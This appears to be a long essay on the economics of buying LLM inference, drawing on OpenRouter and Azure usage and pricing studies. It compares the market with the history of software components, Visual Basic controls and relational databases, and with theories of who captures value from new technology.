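The best data on what buyers pay come from the routing service OpenRouter. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) gathered its published prices from July 2023 onward and its daily usage from January 2025 onward. They added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud of how much each business customer used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. Three of the four researchers have ties to Microsoft or Amazon, both of which sell inference.

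The two data sets cover different customers. OpenRouter's customers tend to be start-ups and app developers, and programming accounts for nearly half of their recent tokens. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established, but Azure sold mostly OpenAI models during those years.

The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid in 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because customers were buying better models. The median model, weighted by tokens, scored 0.30 on a general index of ability in January and 0.44 by the end of the year.

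Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a further version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, based only on OpenRouter. The blogger asator, in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, quotes its comparison of language models with personal computers and smartphones. Computers and smartphones fell modestly in price while their abilities grew enormously, whereas language models have become both much cheaper and much more capable.

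Customers don't always upgrade to the best model. In December 2025, 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less, although the best scored over 0.7. Many jobs evidently don't need the strongest model. A translation customer who is happy with last year's quality can keep the savings, while a company building a coding agent may spend them on a better model.

A bill also depends on how many tokens a request uses. Suppose one model charges $2 per million output tokens and writes 3,200 tokens to answer a customer's question, mostly hidden reasoning. Another charges $10 and writes 400. The first answer costs 0.64 cents and the second 0.4 cents, so the model with the lower price per token costs more. Chen and colleagues call this the price reversal phenomenon in a 2026 paper cited by *The Price of Thinking* (2026). Agents add to the total because they send many requests for one job.

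Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (July 2026) reported that businesses had become more conscious of their rising token bills. Some were using OpenRouter to compare prices and move simpler tasks to cheaper models. Buyers of a commodity behave this way, but these businesses were doing so only for the simpler tasks.

### Cheap open models and expensive closed ones

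The number of suppliers has grown quickly. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. The number of companies making the models rose from 43 to 85 over 2025, but only 10 of those 85 made closed models, a number unchanged since April. Most of the new competition was therefore among makers and hosts of open-weight models. Du estimates that OpenAI's share of the wider market fell from 65% to 34% in the three years to early 2026.

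Having more sellers doesn't always increase competition. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models, but the price is almost always the same wherever a customer buys. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to contracts that require uniform prices. Closed models also tend to keep their launch price until they are retired, and new versions often launch at the same price as the old ones. In a typical week, about 1.8% of closed models changed price, compared with 5.5% of open ones. Weighted by use, the figures were 0.9% and 10.5%.

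Open-weight models cost far less than closed ones. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that, after adjusting for scores and the length of input the models accept, open models were 85% to 91% cheaper, depending on the other controls. According to *Position* (2026), a paper about the energy used to produce tokens, American suppliers' list prices for output in late April 2026 were roughly 3 to 30 times those of Chinese suppliers, many of which publish their models' parameters. That comparison doesn't adjust for quality or speed, so part of the gap must reflect better products.

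Open models had about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December, despite a discount of nearly 90%. If buyers treated models with equal scores as interchangeable, that discount should have won the open models almost the whole market. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the open models' share was consistently below 30%, which the August figure contradicts.

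Open-weight models had about a third of use on OpenRouter in late 2025, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of OpenRouter's own records by employees of the company and of the venture capital firm a16z. Competition among open-weight models also grew. DeepSeek's models had more than half of open-weight use in late 2024, but a year later no single model had more than a quarter.

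Demirer and colleagues suggest two reasons why so many buyers pay more. Test scores may miss abilities that matter to customers, or customers may distrust open models because of privacy, reputation or weaker support. Other researchers have found that hosts vary in accuracy and error reporting, which would give customers some reason to be wary. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes opposing forecasts for this market: some people fear that a few companies will end up with nearly all of it, while others expect capable open models to turn inference into a commodity. OpenRouter's 2025 data fit neither forecast well, since open models had a large minority of tokens and the leading closed supplier kept changing.

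Open models can limit prices even for customers who never use them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the strongest models. A supplier that charged a high price for year-old abilities would soon be competing with a model that customers could run on their own computers. The supplier can protect a high price only by improving its model or by selling something along with it. This fits the pattern in prices, which fall quickly for old abilities but not for the newest ones.

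Open-weight hosts should come closest to Bertrand competition, because they sell the same parameters. Yet their prices varied widely, and for some models the standard deviation was 1.7 times the average price. Faster hosts charged more, but Demirer and colleagues thought differences like speed could not explain so large a spread. On AI Ping, prices for popular models stayed close to the official price, so the widest gaps may involve models that few people buy. Many open models have no price competition among hosts. On OpenRouter in late 2025, 137 had a single host and 14 had ten or more.

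After a new model launches, changes in the use of existing models show which ones customers treat as substitutes for it. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. The launches of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model, and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 seem to have added new use without taking it from other models. Grok Code Fast 1 gained a large share within a week, partly because a popular coding app offered it free. On Azure, by contrast, GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 drew customers away from both leading models.

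These comparisons have no control group and cover only about 20 days on either side of a launch, so they would miss a slower move between suppliers. The leading models on OpenRouter did change over longer periods. The ten most-used models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of tokens, and none of them had existed in February. A company therefore has only a short time to recover the cost of training each model.

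Most customers rely mainly on one model at a time. Over half of Azure's business customers used only one in a given month in mid-2025, down from more than three-quarters two years earlier. Among those that used several, most sent over 90% of their tokens to one, although a substantial number sent at least 15% to a second. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms were trying out alternatives rather than using different models for different tasks. Azure's records don't cover purchases made directly from Anthropic or Google, so the true number of customers using several suppliers is probably higher.

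### How strongly buyers respond to price

Buyers of a commodity should respond sharply when one seller cuts its price. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity sold when the price rises by 1%. In perfect Bertrand competition this elasticity is infinite, because a seller that charges a cent more than its rival sells nothing.

Demirer and colleagues used 32,539 daily observations of open models with more than one host to estimate how a host's price affects its sales. Their preferred calculation compares hosts of the same model on the same day and adjusts for each host's usual popularity, speed and input limit. It gives a price elasticity of −1.11, which means that a host that cut its price by 10% would sell about 12% more.

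A host that cuts its price by 10% would sell only about 12% more, which is a weak response for identical products. Its revenue would rise by only about 1%, and it would have to pay for 12% more computing. Taken literally, the estimate implies that hosts have almost no reason to undercut one another. The standard formula for a profit-maximising price is c × e/(e − 1), where c is the running cost and e is the elasticity without its minus sign, so with e = 1.11 the best price would be about ten times the running cost. Dozens of new hosts would quickly compete such a margin away, so the estimate probably understates the response over months. It measures reactions from one day to the next, and many customers don't check prices daily. It may also overstate the customers' own response, because OpenRouter's software often picks the host and takes price into account.

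Aubakirova and colleagues found a much weaker relationship. They compared each model's average price, after discounts for repeated input, with how much customers used it. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. They conclude that demand is fairly insensitive to price and that language models do not yet behave like a commodity.

The two results differ mainly because Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models, whereas Demirer and colleagues compared sellers of the same one. Better models cost more and also attract more use, so in a comparison across models the effect of quality hides the effect of price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1.96 per million tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 15 cents, yet customers used Claude about one and a half times as much. That doesn't show that Claude's users would ignore a price rise. Demirer and colleagues' own estimate depended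 heavily on the method, with an elasticity of only −0.55 before they allowed for differences between models.

The flat line is still evidence that the models aren't interchangeable, because nobody would pay 13 times as much for the same thing. But market power depends on how many customers Anthropic would lose by raising its price, which the line doesn't show. Neither study measured that, and the prices of closed models rarely change, so there is little variation to study.

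Demirer and colleagues also used their estimate to test the Jevons paradox, in which people spend more on a resource when it becomes cheaper. Customers can switch between hosts more easily than they can change how much AI they use overall, so the elasticity for the whole market should be well below 1.11, and a sudden price cut would probably reduce total spending. Over several years, however, falling prices may lead companies to build new products that use far more tokens. The growth in OpenRouter's traffic is consistent with that.

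### What a seller's menu reveals

A supplier that could charge only its running cost would have no reason to design complicated prices. A supplier's plans, versions and discounts can therefore show whether it has market power, the ability to keep its price above cost without losing its customers.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, worked out what a single seller with no competitors would do. Such a seller knows that some buyers value the service more than others, but cannot tell which buyers are which. Its best strategy is a menu of plans, each with a fixed fee and a price per token. The price per token is the running cost multiplied by a markup m, which depends on the buyer's value v:

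m = v / (v − (1 − G(v))/g(v))

Here G(v) is the share of buyers whose value is below v, and g(v) measures how common buyers at exactly v are. In the paper's worked example, values run from 0 to 1 and the formula becomes 2v/(3v − 1). The seller offers nothing that buyers below one-third would want, and the others choose plans like these:

| Buyer's value | Token price, as a multiple of cost | Fixed fee, in the example's units |
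|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| 0.67 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.71 |

Heavy users pay a large fee and buy tokens at close to cost. Light users pay almost no fee but a high price per token, which stops heavy users from choosing the light plan. (The paper's abstract describes markups as higher for more intensive users, which fits the fee but not the token price.) A competitor could undercut this pricing by selling tokens at cost with no fee, which every buyer would prefer.

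Subscriptions to AI assistants look much like these menus, but developers usually pay a flat price per token with no fee. *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026) reports Smolin's view that a seller would choose flat prices if it wanted to maximise the total value of the service instead of its own profit, so API suppliers may be putting growth first.

Other economic models cast doubt on that reading. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) models buyers who differ in how long they are willing to wait. In this model, a profit-maximising seller also charges the same price per task regardless of how much a customer buys. It earns more by selling fast and slow service at different prices, which yielded 26% to 66% more profit than the best single tier in calculations based on Nvidia hardware. Flat token prices alone therefore can't show whether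 a supplier is making a profit.

Price differences between versions of a model can be more informative, provided they don't simply reflect costs. Slow batch processing is cheaper partly because the supplier can run it when its computers would otherwise be idle. But in January 2025 OpenAI charged more to run a fine-tuned model than the standard version. Bergemann and colleagues point out that fine-tuning doesn't make a model larger, so it should not affect the cost of running it. Customers who had paid for fine-tuning had shown that they valued the result, and they could not easily take it to another supplier. Part of the higher price may still have reflected a real cost, because a supplier can't share a customized model among thousands of customers.

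*Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, a later version of Bergemann and colleagues' paper, adds competition from open models. In its analysis, buyers who value the service least move to the open model, those who value it most stay, and the closed supplier does best by cutting prices for the customers in between. OpenAI's pricing fits this fairly well. In July 2024, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o mini at 15 cents per million input tokens, two months after DeepSeek-V2 appeared at 14 cents, while OpenAI's strongest models remained expensive.

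### Translating a million characters

Competition should be strongest in translation, because the task is standard and many models can do it. OpenRouter's customers used weaker models for translation than for any other category that Demirer and colleagues examined. They paid 17 cents per million input tokens for it, compared with $1.40 for search-engine optimisation, at the other end of the range.

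Translation was also the most concentrated category. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. Translation scored close to 8,000, as would a market split roughly 89% to 11% between two suppliers. In most markets that would suggest weak competition, but price competition could also produce it, because if buyers care mainly about price, the cheapest adequate model should win nearly all of them. Aubakirova and colleagues sorted requests using Google's text-classification service, itself a single-task API, and thought much of the "translation" was looking up and rephrasing words.

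Suppose a developer wants to translate a million characters of English, roughly two novels, into French. A common rule of thumb is four characters to a token, so the text is about 250,000 tokens. The translation might take 300,000, because French is usually longer. If the program sends a paragraph of 1,000 characters at a time, with 100 tokens of instructions, the instructions add another 100,000 tokens. The general model therefore reads 350,000 tokens and writes 300,000. At 2025 list prices, before free allowances and discounts, the costs were:

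| Service | List price | Cost of a million characters |
|---|---|---|
| Google's dedicated translation service | $20 per million characters | $20.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | $2 per million input tokens, $8 per million output tokens | $3.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 and $0.40 | $0.16 |

For GPT-4.1 the sum is 0.35 × $2 + 0.3 × $8, or $3.10. The dedicated service cost more than six times as much as the stronger general model and about 130 times as much as the cheaper one. A dedicated model is usually smaller than a general one, so its running cost probably doesn't explain the difference. Prices have not fallen to cost everywhere, even for the most standardised task.

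The comparison depends on how much work the general model does. If it wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each paragraph, the bill at GPT-4.1's price would rise to $11.10. Copying the University of Amsterdam group's method from the 2026 translation contest, with eight candidate translations and 28 comparisons per paragraph, would cost about $80 with GPT-4.1, four times the price of the dedicated service. The same method would cost only about $4 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The general model is much cheaper only if a developer accepts a single attempt or uses a cheap model.

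A dedicated service may also offer features that a price per character doesn't reflect, such as translating a whole document while keeping its layout. And the saving can be too small to matter. A company that translates a million characters a month would save about $17 a month by moving from Google's service to GPT-4.1. Checking the new translations on 460 labelled cases takes about 15 hours, which costs $450 at $30 an hour, or more than two years of savings. At a billion characters a month, the savings would cover the cost of the same test in less than a day.

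## What happened to earlier software components

Companies sold small software components to other programmers long before machine learning APIs existed. Their customers often had the same problem as a company that translates only a little text, because checking a product could cost more than using it saved. In Dataquest's *The Great Components Flood*, a part-time seller of components wrote that evaluating one could take as much effort as writing it from scratch. But some ready-made software spread to almost every business, and a few of its makers earned billions.

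### A catalogue of standard parts

The plan to buy software parts from a catalogue goes back to a NATO conference in October 1968. In his talk there, published as *Mass Produced Software Components*, McIlroy (1969) asked why programmers could not order standard routines as engineers order screws or resistors. He worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had about 100 general-purpose computers from a dozen manufacturers, and people there rewrote much the same supporting software for each one.

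His example was a routine for calculating sines. Buyers would need different levels of precision, and he thought ten versions might cover the range. Each would come in two number formats, five input ranges and three levels of protection against bad input, which makes 10 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 300 routines. He did not want features that buyers would never use to slow their programs or take up memory. He conceded that a company that wrote all 300 one at a time "would certainly go broke", and that some of them might never sell. He wanted suppliers to write a few general versions and have a program generate the rest, with most options fixed at the time of sale.

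McIlroy thought no existing supplier would mass-produce software components. A computing journal published algorithms, but it relied on volunteers' submissions, used one programming language and offered no variants. Software companies could usually raise large sums only for large products, such as compilers. Computer manufacturers wrote a great deal of fairly reliable software, but they cared about whole systems and treated the parts as incidental. He therefore suggested that the government pay for a pilot plant, although he would consider it a failure if it needed outside support for long.

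Two objections from his audience bear on machine learning. D'Agapeyeff said that small parts were not worth buying, because a programmer with a good description could quickly write the routine and adapt it. That may be true of a sine routine, but no programmer can write a good translation program from a description. Gill asked what a company sells when it sells software. An API supplier sells the results and keeps the program.

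McIlroy expected his customers to be specialists in building systems, with computer manufacturers as the largest buyers. The forecast of the 2010s was more ambitious about who the customers would be, because it included developers who knew nothing about how the machine learning components worked.

### Parts that customers could copy

Twenty-six years later, in *Software's Chronic Crisis*, Gibbs (1994) interviewed two people who had tried to sell software components. David Fisher's company was very good at three of the ten or so technologies inside a compiler, but it found no practical way to sell them separately, so it had to sell whole compilers. Brad Cox's company sold small components modelled on computer chips, but customers would not pay nearly enough to cover development costs. His staff had to adapt each component by hand for each customer, and buyers expected to pay once and then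 make free copies.

Cox proposed charging customers every time they used a part, with a computer network reporting the usage. He compared this to the music industry, which collects a royalty whenever a radio station plays a song. By then Fisher had joined a US government agency and was distributing $150 million in research grants to help create a market for software parts. He expected to see only isolated examples within five to seven years.

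API suppliers now charge much as Cox proposed, and customers can't copy the models, which stay on the suppliers' computers. General models also reduce the other problem that defeated him, because customers can adapt a model themselves by writing a prompt. But Cox's parts would have run on the customer's machine at no expense to Cox, while a model's supplier has to pay for the computing used to produce every answer.

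### Why the giants survived

In *Software Components* (2004), based on a 1999 talk, Lampson explained why the market for small components had failed and predicted that it would keep failing. He was a computer scientist at Microsoft, which sold several of the large products he praised, but his reasons do not depend on that.

Butler Lampson estimated that a reusable software component costs three to five times as much as a good module written for one system. The extra money pays for wider testing, fuller documentation and years of unchanged behaviour. If the module costs $10,000, the reusable component would cost $30,000 to $50,000. At $99 a copy, a common price in the 1990s, the seller would need about 300 to 500 buyers to recover that. Finding that many buyers is hard because there are so many components, each cheap and specialised.

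Buyers also have to learn how much memory a part uses, how it reports errors and which bugs it has. Documentation usually leaves some of this out, so rewriting the part may be more predictable than buying it. Parts from different authors also make different assumptions about data, memory and errors. A program with three parts has three pairs that might clash, and one with ten parts has 45.

Operating systems, databases and browsers avoid these problems because they are so large. Lampson put them at five million lines of code or more. Writing even 1% of a 20-million-line product would take 200,000 lines, so customers buy the product instead, and the large market pays for manuals and support. The vendor makes sure the parts of the product work together. A program built on such components might use 100 times the computing power of one designed for the job. Lampson considered this good engineering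 because programmers were scarcer than hardware.

Successful components did not always earn money. Linux is free, and Netscape, one of the two browsers Lampson named, lost its market to Internet Explorer, which Microsoft gave away.

A general model has most of the advantages of the giant components Lampson described. Few customers could train one, the market is large, and a developer who uses one model for several jobs has to reconcile the assumptions of fewer suppliers. General models have replaced many single-task services, which fits his argument, although translation and speech recognition have survived as separate products. His view of waste also holds up fairly well, since a model that can write code is far more than anyone needs to translate a menu but can still be cheaper than a dedicated translation service.

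Lampson thought a large software product was worth the effort of learning because its specification, though long, was much shorter than its code. This reasoning applies poorly to a general machine learning model, which has no such specification, so developers have to test it to understand what it does.

### Small parts that cost nothing

Programmers now use small parts constantly, which Lampson had thought unlikely. They get them from package libraries, which are free public collections of code such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) reported 244 billion downloads from npm and 23 billion from PyPI. Those totals include repeated downloads by automated systems, so they are a poor measure of how many people use the code. The average npm package relied on nearly 90 others, directly or indirectly. JavaScript programmers often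 package a single function, much as McIlroy wanted.

Programs with ninety parts still run, even though those parts form 4,005 possible pairs. Most of the possible clashes never arise because each package interacts with only a few others and all of them use the same language. Lampson seems to have overestimated this problem. But the libraries do have maintenance problems, and *An Introduction to Software Ecosystems* (2023) lists security holes, licence conflicts, updates that break older programs, and outdated packages.

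Lampson was largely right that nobody would pay for small parts. Many authors publish packages for free because they need the code themselves, want a reputation or have an employer who pays them. In *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020), Lampson still thought that usually no business model could cover the cost of a reusable part, but he accepted that a well-maintained library could be a safe source of parts. For small parts, he generally advised programmers to copy the code and change it as they liked.

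The price of these packages has therefore fallen to zero, the cost of making another copy. Open-weight models are also free to copy, but running a large one requires expensive hardware, while a free sorting routine runs on any laptop.

### Visual Basic controls

The best market for small software components in the 1990s grew up around Visual Basic, a programming tool that Microsoft launched in 1991. Its users built a program's screens by dragging ready-made controls, such as buttons, text boxes and tables of records, onto a form. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *Profile* of the vendor ComponentOne, drawing even a basic window in C took a lot of complex code. Microsoft let other companies add their own controls to Visual Basic's toolbox. These companies sold controls singly for about $99, and later in suites for hundreds of dollars.

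Someone who could not have written a control could therefore build a useful business program. For example, an office worker with modest programming skills could use a table control linked to a database to make a screen for looking up and correcting customers' orders. Before version 5, in 1997, users could not write controls in Visual Basic. *Creating Your Own Controls* explains that they needed a lower-level language such as C++. Specialists wrote the difficult parts, and the people who used those parts mainly needed to know what the program was for. The forecast for machine learning described the same division of work.

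Wrox Press' *C++ and Visual Basic* (1998) argues that controls delivered the code reuse C++ had promised, whereas programmers kept rewriting C++ parts for each project. Lampson disagreed, writing that a program could use a couple of controls but would fail with ten. Neither side offered measurements, and Wrox published programming books, so it had reason to be enthusiastic. Lampson did accept that parts could work together on a shared platform if one organisation took responsibility for all of them. Microsoft did some of that for Visual Basic by setting the rules that every control had to follow.

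By January 1998, Microsoft (1998) counted 3.2 million Visual Basic developers and more than 6,000 controls for sale. Many buyers were programmers at large companies. The head of ComponentSource, an online store for software components, told Computerworld in *Java Components Speeding Web Development* that 90% of its customers were large enterprises.

Forecasters expected the software component business to grow much larger than it did. The Giga Information Group put the market for controls and similar parts at $670 million in 1998 and predicted that it would quadruple by 2001, to about $2.7 billion. IDC forecast a software component market of nearly $2 billion for 2002, while Ovum, which included tools and services, forecast $64 billion. The companies that lasted were small by comparison. ComponentOne had about 85 employees, although it said that three-quarters of the Fortune 100 used its products.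 In 2014, Progress Software agreed to pay $262.5 million for Telerik, which made similar components and had 1.4 million developers in its community. Telerik's yearly revenue was just over $60 million, or about $43 per developer.

Free components and weak quality control held prices down. Programmers could use a free set of components to add email to an application within hours. The seller who wrote for Dataquest earned $500 to $1,000 a month and described download sites filling up with hundreds of new components a day, most of them poor. Good products got lost, and their makers had to spend more of their time on promotion.

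van den Heuvel and Smits (2007), in *Transformation of the Software Components and Web Services Market*, found that the number of parts for sale online rose from 4,109 in 1999 to 39,710 in 2006. Only 17% of the producers offered test reports in 2006. The researchers also examined an early market in web services, which programs called over the internet much as they call a machine-learning API. Almost all of these services were simple, such as weather forecasts or a joke of the day, and 1,561 of the 4,202 in one catalogue no longer worked. Buyers of general models have better information, because firms such as Artificial Analysis test the products independently.

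Vendors of controls depended on Microsoft, which sometimes took over what they had built. It licensed a table control called FlexGrid 2 from VideoSoft and included it with Visual Basic, so customers no longer had to buy one separately. VideoSoft had a third version ready, with more than 100 new features. Its founder, Gustavo Eydelsteyn, told Visual Studio Magazine that the business could be good for companies willing to rethink their main products every three years. Companies that sell a thin layer on top of a general model run a similar risk, because the model's supplier can add the same feature to its next version.

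Microsoft also changed the format of controls. Microsoft's *TN027* explains that the original controls were 16-bit code, which newer 32-bit programs could not call directly. Vendors had to replace them, then went through another change when Microsoft introduced .NET. *VS .Net to Broaden Component Market* (Taft, 2002) reports that in January 2002 ComponentSource was testing whether 7,000 older components could move to .NET. But customers owned their copies, so a finished program kept working on the computers it already ran on, unlike a program that calls a retired model.

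### Relational databases

In 2018 Evans compared machine learning to a much larger component, the relational database. Before relational databases appeared in the late 1970s, a company usually needed custom engineering to list all the customers who had bought a certain product and lived in a certain city. Relational databases made such questions routine because they store records in tables and can combine them in any way the user asks. By the 1990s nearly all business software contained one.

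Oracle became a large company by selling databases, and SAP became one by selling software that used them to run companies' orders, stock and accounts. Evans pointed out that nobody dismissed Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, on the grounds that Oracle already had "all the database". He expected machine learning to end up like databases, inside almost every product and hardly noticed. He also argued that one company's database does not improve when another company buys the same software, and that the same is true of machine learning, so neither market should go to a single winner because each new customer improves the product for the others.

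The record supports Evans on the spread of the technology and on the opportunity for application companies. It also shows that a supplier of a widely used component can do very well:

| Company or product | What it earned |
|---|---|
| Oracle's databases, 2005 | About $6.7 billion, or 48.9% of the relational database market |
| Oracle as a whole, year to May 2026 | Revenue of $67.4 billion, net income of $17.0 billion |
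| Oracle's cloud applications, same year | Revenue of $15.9 billion |
| SAP, 2024 | Revenue of about €34 billion |
| Free versions of PostgreSQL and MySQL | Nothing from users who run the software themselves |

The 2005 share comes from the research firm Gartner, as Vaas (2006) reported in *Oracle Eats the Database Market—Again*. Another firm, IDC, put it at 44.6% of a slightly larger market. Oracle (2026) now publishes no separate figure for databases, and it also sells hardware and rents out data centres, so its accounts don't show how much of its profit still comes from databases. Both Oracle and SAP also sell services, so the table cannot show how the money divides between databases and applications.

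Free databases changed the market without ruining the suppliers. Foley reports in *AWS, Microsoft, Oracle, and Google Cloud Lead the Database Market* that Oracle came third in Gartner's ranking by revenue for 2025, behind Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft. Oracle also owns MySQL, which remains extremely popular, as does PostgreSQL. The ranking counts only what companies earn from selling databases or running them for others, so it misses companies that download a free copy and run it themselves.

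Customers now pay largely for someone to run the database. TechTarget's *AWS Named a Cloud Database Leader* (2026), a page advertising a Gartner report, puts the database market at $119.7 billion, 64% of it in cloud databases. Redgate's *What are the top database platforms in 2026?* (2026) recommends PostgreSQL or MySQL, usually run by a cloud company, for most new projects, and Oracle or Microsoft's SQL Server where a large company already uses them. Hosting open-weight models is a similar business.

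### Where the database comparison fails

Switching databases is often harder than switching machine learning models, even though a database's answers are easier to check. Two databases that hold the same records should return the same list of customers in a given city, and a programmer can check it by reading the rows. If a developer asks two models to find the anxious emails in a collection, the lists may differ, and there is no comparable way to check them. But a company's records and years of its software are tied to its database. An application that only sends prompts needs little new code to change models, although its developer still has to test the answers.

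Databases also last much longer than models. The relational design is about 50 years old, and according to Foley the top nine vendors in Gartner's ranking have not changed places for three years. The most popular models on OpenRouter changed completely during 2025. Oracle could earn money for decades from customers who had once chosen its database. Each time a company replaces one of its models, its customers have a reason to test a competitor's, and the company has to persuade them to stay.

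Databases also cost much less to run than language models. A hotel that keeps its bookings in PostgreSQL on its own computer pays almost nothing for one more search, but sending a million requests of 1,000 tokens each to GPT-4.1 would cost it $2,000 at the 2025 price for input alone. A free database therefore leaves the customer with only a small bill for running it, while the cost of running a free model is most of what the customer pays.

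## Who keeps the money

Computers account for much of the cost of running a model, and Nvidia, which makes the chips inside them, has profited most from this. The forecasters of the 2010s expected the makers of finished products to earn more than the suppliers of machine learning, but so far much of the profit has gone to Nvidia, which supplies those suppliers.

### Dividing $1.80

Suppose a company charges each customer $10 a month to caption videos, and $2 of that pays for a speech recognition API. Competition among API suppliers then cuts that cost to 20 cents, so somebody gains $1.80 a month per customer.

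If a dozen other companies sell equally good captions, they buy from the same API suppliers and save the same $1.80, and competition brings the price down to $8.20. The customers keep the whole saving, because a cheaper API gives no company an advantage when its rivals can buy it too.

If nobody sells a close substitute, the company keeps more of the saving, but usually not all of it. Suppose it has 8,000 customers at $10 a month and would gain 1,000 more for each dollar it took off the price. While the API bill is $2 per customer, it earns 8,000 × $8, or $64,000 a month before other costs, which is the most it could earn at any price. Once the bill falls to 20 cents, the best price is $9.10, at which it has 8,900 customers and earns $79,210 a month. Each customer saves 90 cents, half the fall in cost, because a monopolist always passes on half when demand follows a straight line.

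The saving can also go to another supplier:

| Market | Price of captions | Who gains the $1.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar captioning products | $8.20 | The customers |
| No close substitute | $9.10 | The company and its customers, 90 cents each |
| Only one API is good enough, and its price goes back to $2 | $10.00 | The API supplier |
| Customers can buy only through one video platform, which raises its fee by $1.80 | $10.00 | The platform |

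The platform could also add its own free captions, and the company might then lose all its customers. Descript was better protected because it sold an editor as well as transcripts, so a competitor would have had to copy both.

### Why profit goes to whatever is scarce

David Teece, an economist at Berkeley's business school, asked in 1986 why companies that invent a product so often lose the profit to others. In a revised version of that paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, he discusses the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. Its inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, shared a Nobel Prize in 1979. But EMI had lost the lead by 1978, first to Technicare and then to General Electric, and soon afterwards left the business. Hospitals needed training and servicing to use such an advanced machine. EMI couldn't provide them, while its two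 competitors already had sales and service staff for medical equipment and could copy the scanner's main features.

Teece's explanation depends on how easily others can copy an invention and who owns the other things needed to sell it, which he calls complementary assets. Some are generic, such as a factory that can make any running shoe, and others are specialised, such as the service network EMI lacked. An inventor whose product is easy to copy can safely rent a generic asset, because many companies offer one. If a single company controls a specialised asset, it can demand a large share of the profit, or in an extreme case all of it. These assets matter less while companies are still trying out different designs. Once the industry settles on one, companies compete on price, and whoever owns the assets gains the advantage.

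Teece notes that trade secrets protect a product only if the company can sell it without revealing how it works. An API allows this, but competitors can still train their own models with similar methods, and several publish theirs as open-weight models. This makes a model's abilities easier to copy than the model itself, and gives more power to companies that have scarce chips, data centres and established customer relationships.

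Teece's later paper, *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018), classed AI as an "enabling technology" that many industries can build on. Pioneers of such technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create. Like Evans, Teece expected specialised machine-learning businesses to do best. His reason was that a narrowly focused algorithm learns faster, but general models have since weakened that argument too.

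In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager, advised companies to try to turn their products' complements into commodities. Complements are products that people tend to buy together, such as flights and hotel rooms. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people need hotel rooms there, so hotels can charge more.

His best example is the personal computer. IBM built it from standard parts and published how they connected, so other companies competed to sell cheap memory cards and printers, and demand for the computers rose. But IBM had licensed the operating system from Microsoft without exclusive rights. Microsoft sold the same system to companies that copied IBM's design, and competition from those companies drove down the price of computers. Every computer still needed an operating system, so Microsoft kept a profit that the computer makers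 could not.

Nvidia may be doing something similar. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer's summary of a company filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Every company that hosts an open-weight model needs chips, so free models are a complement of Nvidia's product. Cheaper and more plentiful models would probably help its sales, though Nvidia may have other reasons for the purchase.

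Spolsky also warned that small differences can stop a product from being a commodity. He could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell, but he kept using his old web browser partly because a rival lacked a keyboard shortcut he relied on. Models from different suppliers differ in more important ways, such as how often they guess.

### Cheap prediction and costly judgement

The third theory explains why customers might gain when machine learning gets cheaper. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) treats AI as cheap prediction, meaning using known information to fill in what is missing. A bank can use prediction to estimate how likely a card payment is to be fraudulent. It still has to work out how much it loses by approving a fraud or by turning away an honest customer, a step the economists call judgement.

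An example simplified from their model shows how the two interact. A grocer can order an extra crate of yogurt each week. Hot and cold weeks are equally common. The crate either always earns $10 in hot weeks or always loses $20 in them, and the same is true of cold weeks. The grocer doesn't know which outcome applies to either kind of week. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the outcome for hot weeks is independent of the one for cold weeks.

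| What the grocer knows | Best policy | Average profit a week |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Never order the crate | $0 |
| Next week's weather | Never order the crate | $0 |
| Which weeks suit the crate | Order only if both kinds do | $2.50 |
| Both | Order when next week suits it | $5.00 |

The forecast is worth nothing without the judgement, because an order in either kind of week loses an average of $5. It is worth $2.50 a week to a grocer who has already made the judgement. A cheap forecast raises the value of the judgement from $2.50 to $5 a week.

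In McKinsey's *The economics of artificial intelligence* (2018), Agrawal gave the example of a real start-up that forecast demand for foods such as yogurt. He said its predictions had no value until a grocer used them to decide how much to buy. He expected cheap prediction to raise the value of a company's data, judgement and ability to act, all of which established businesses often have.

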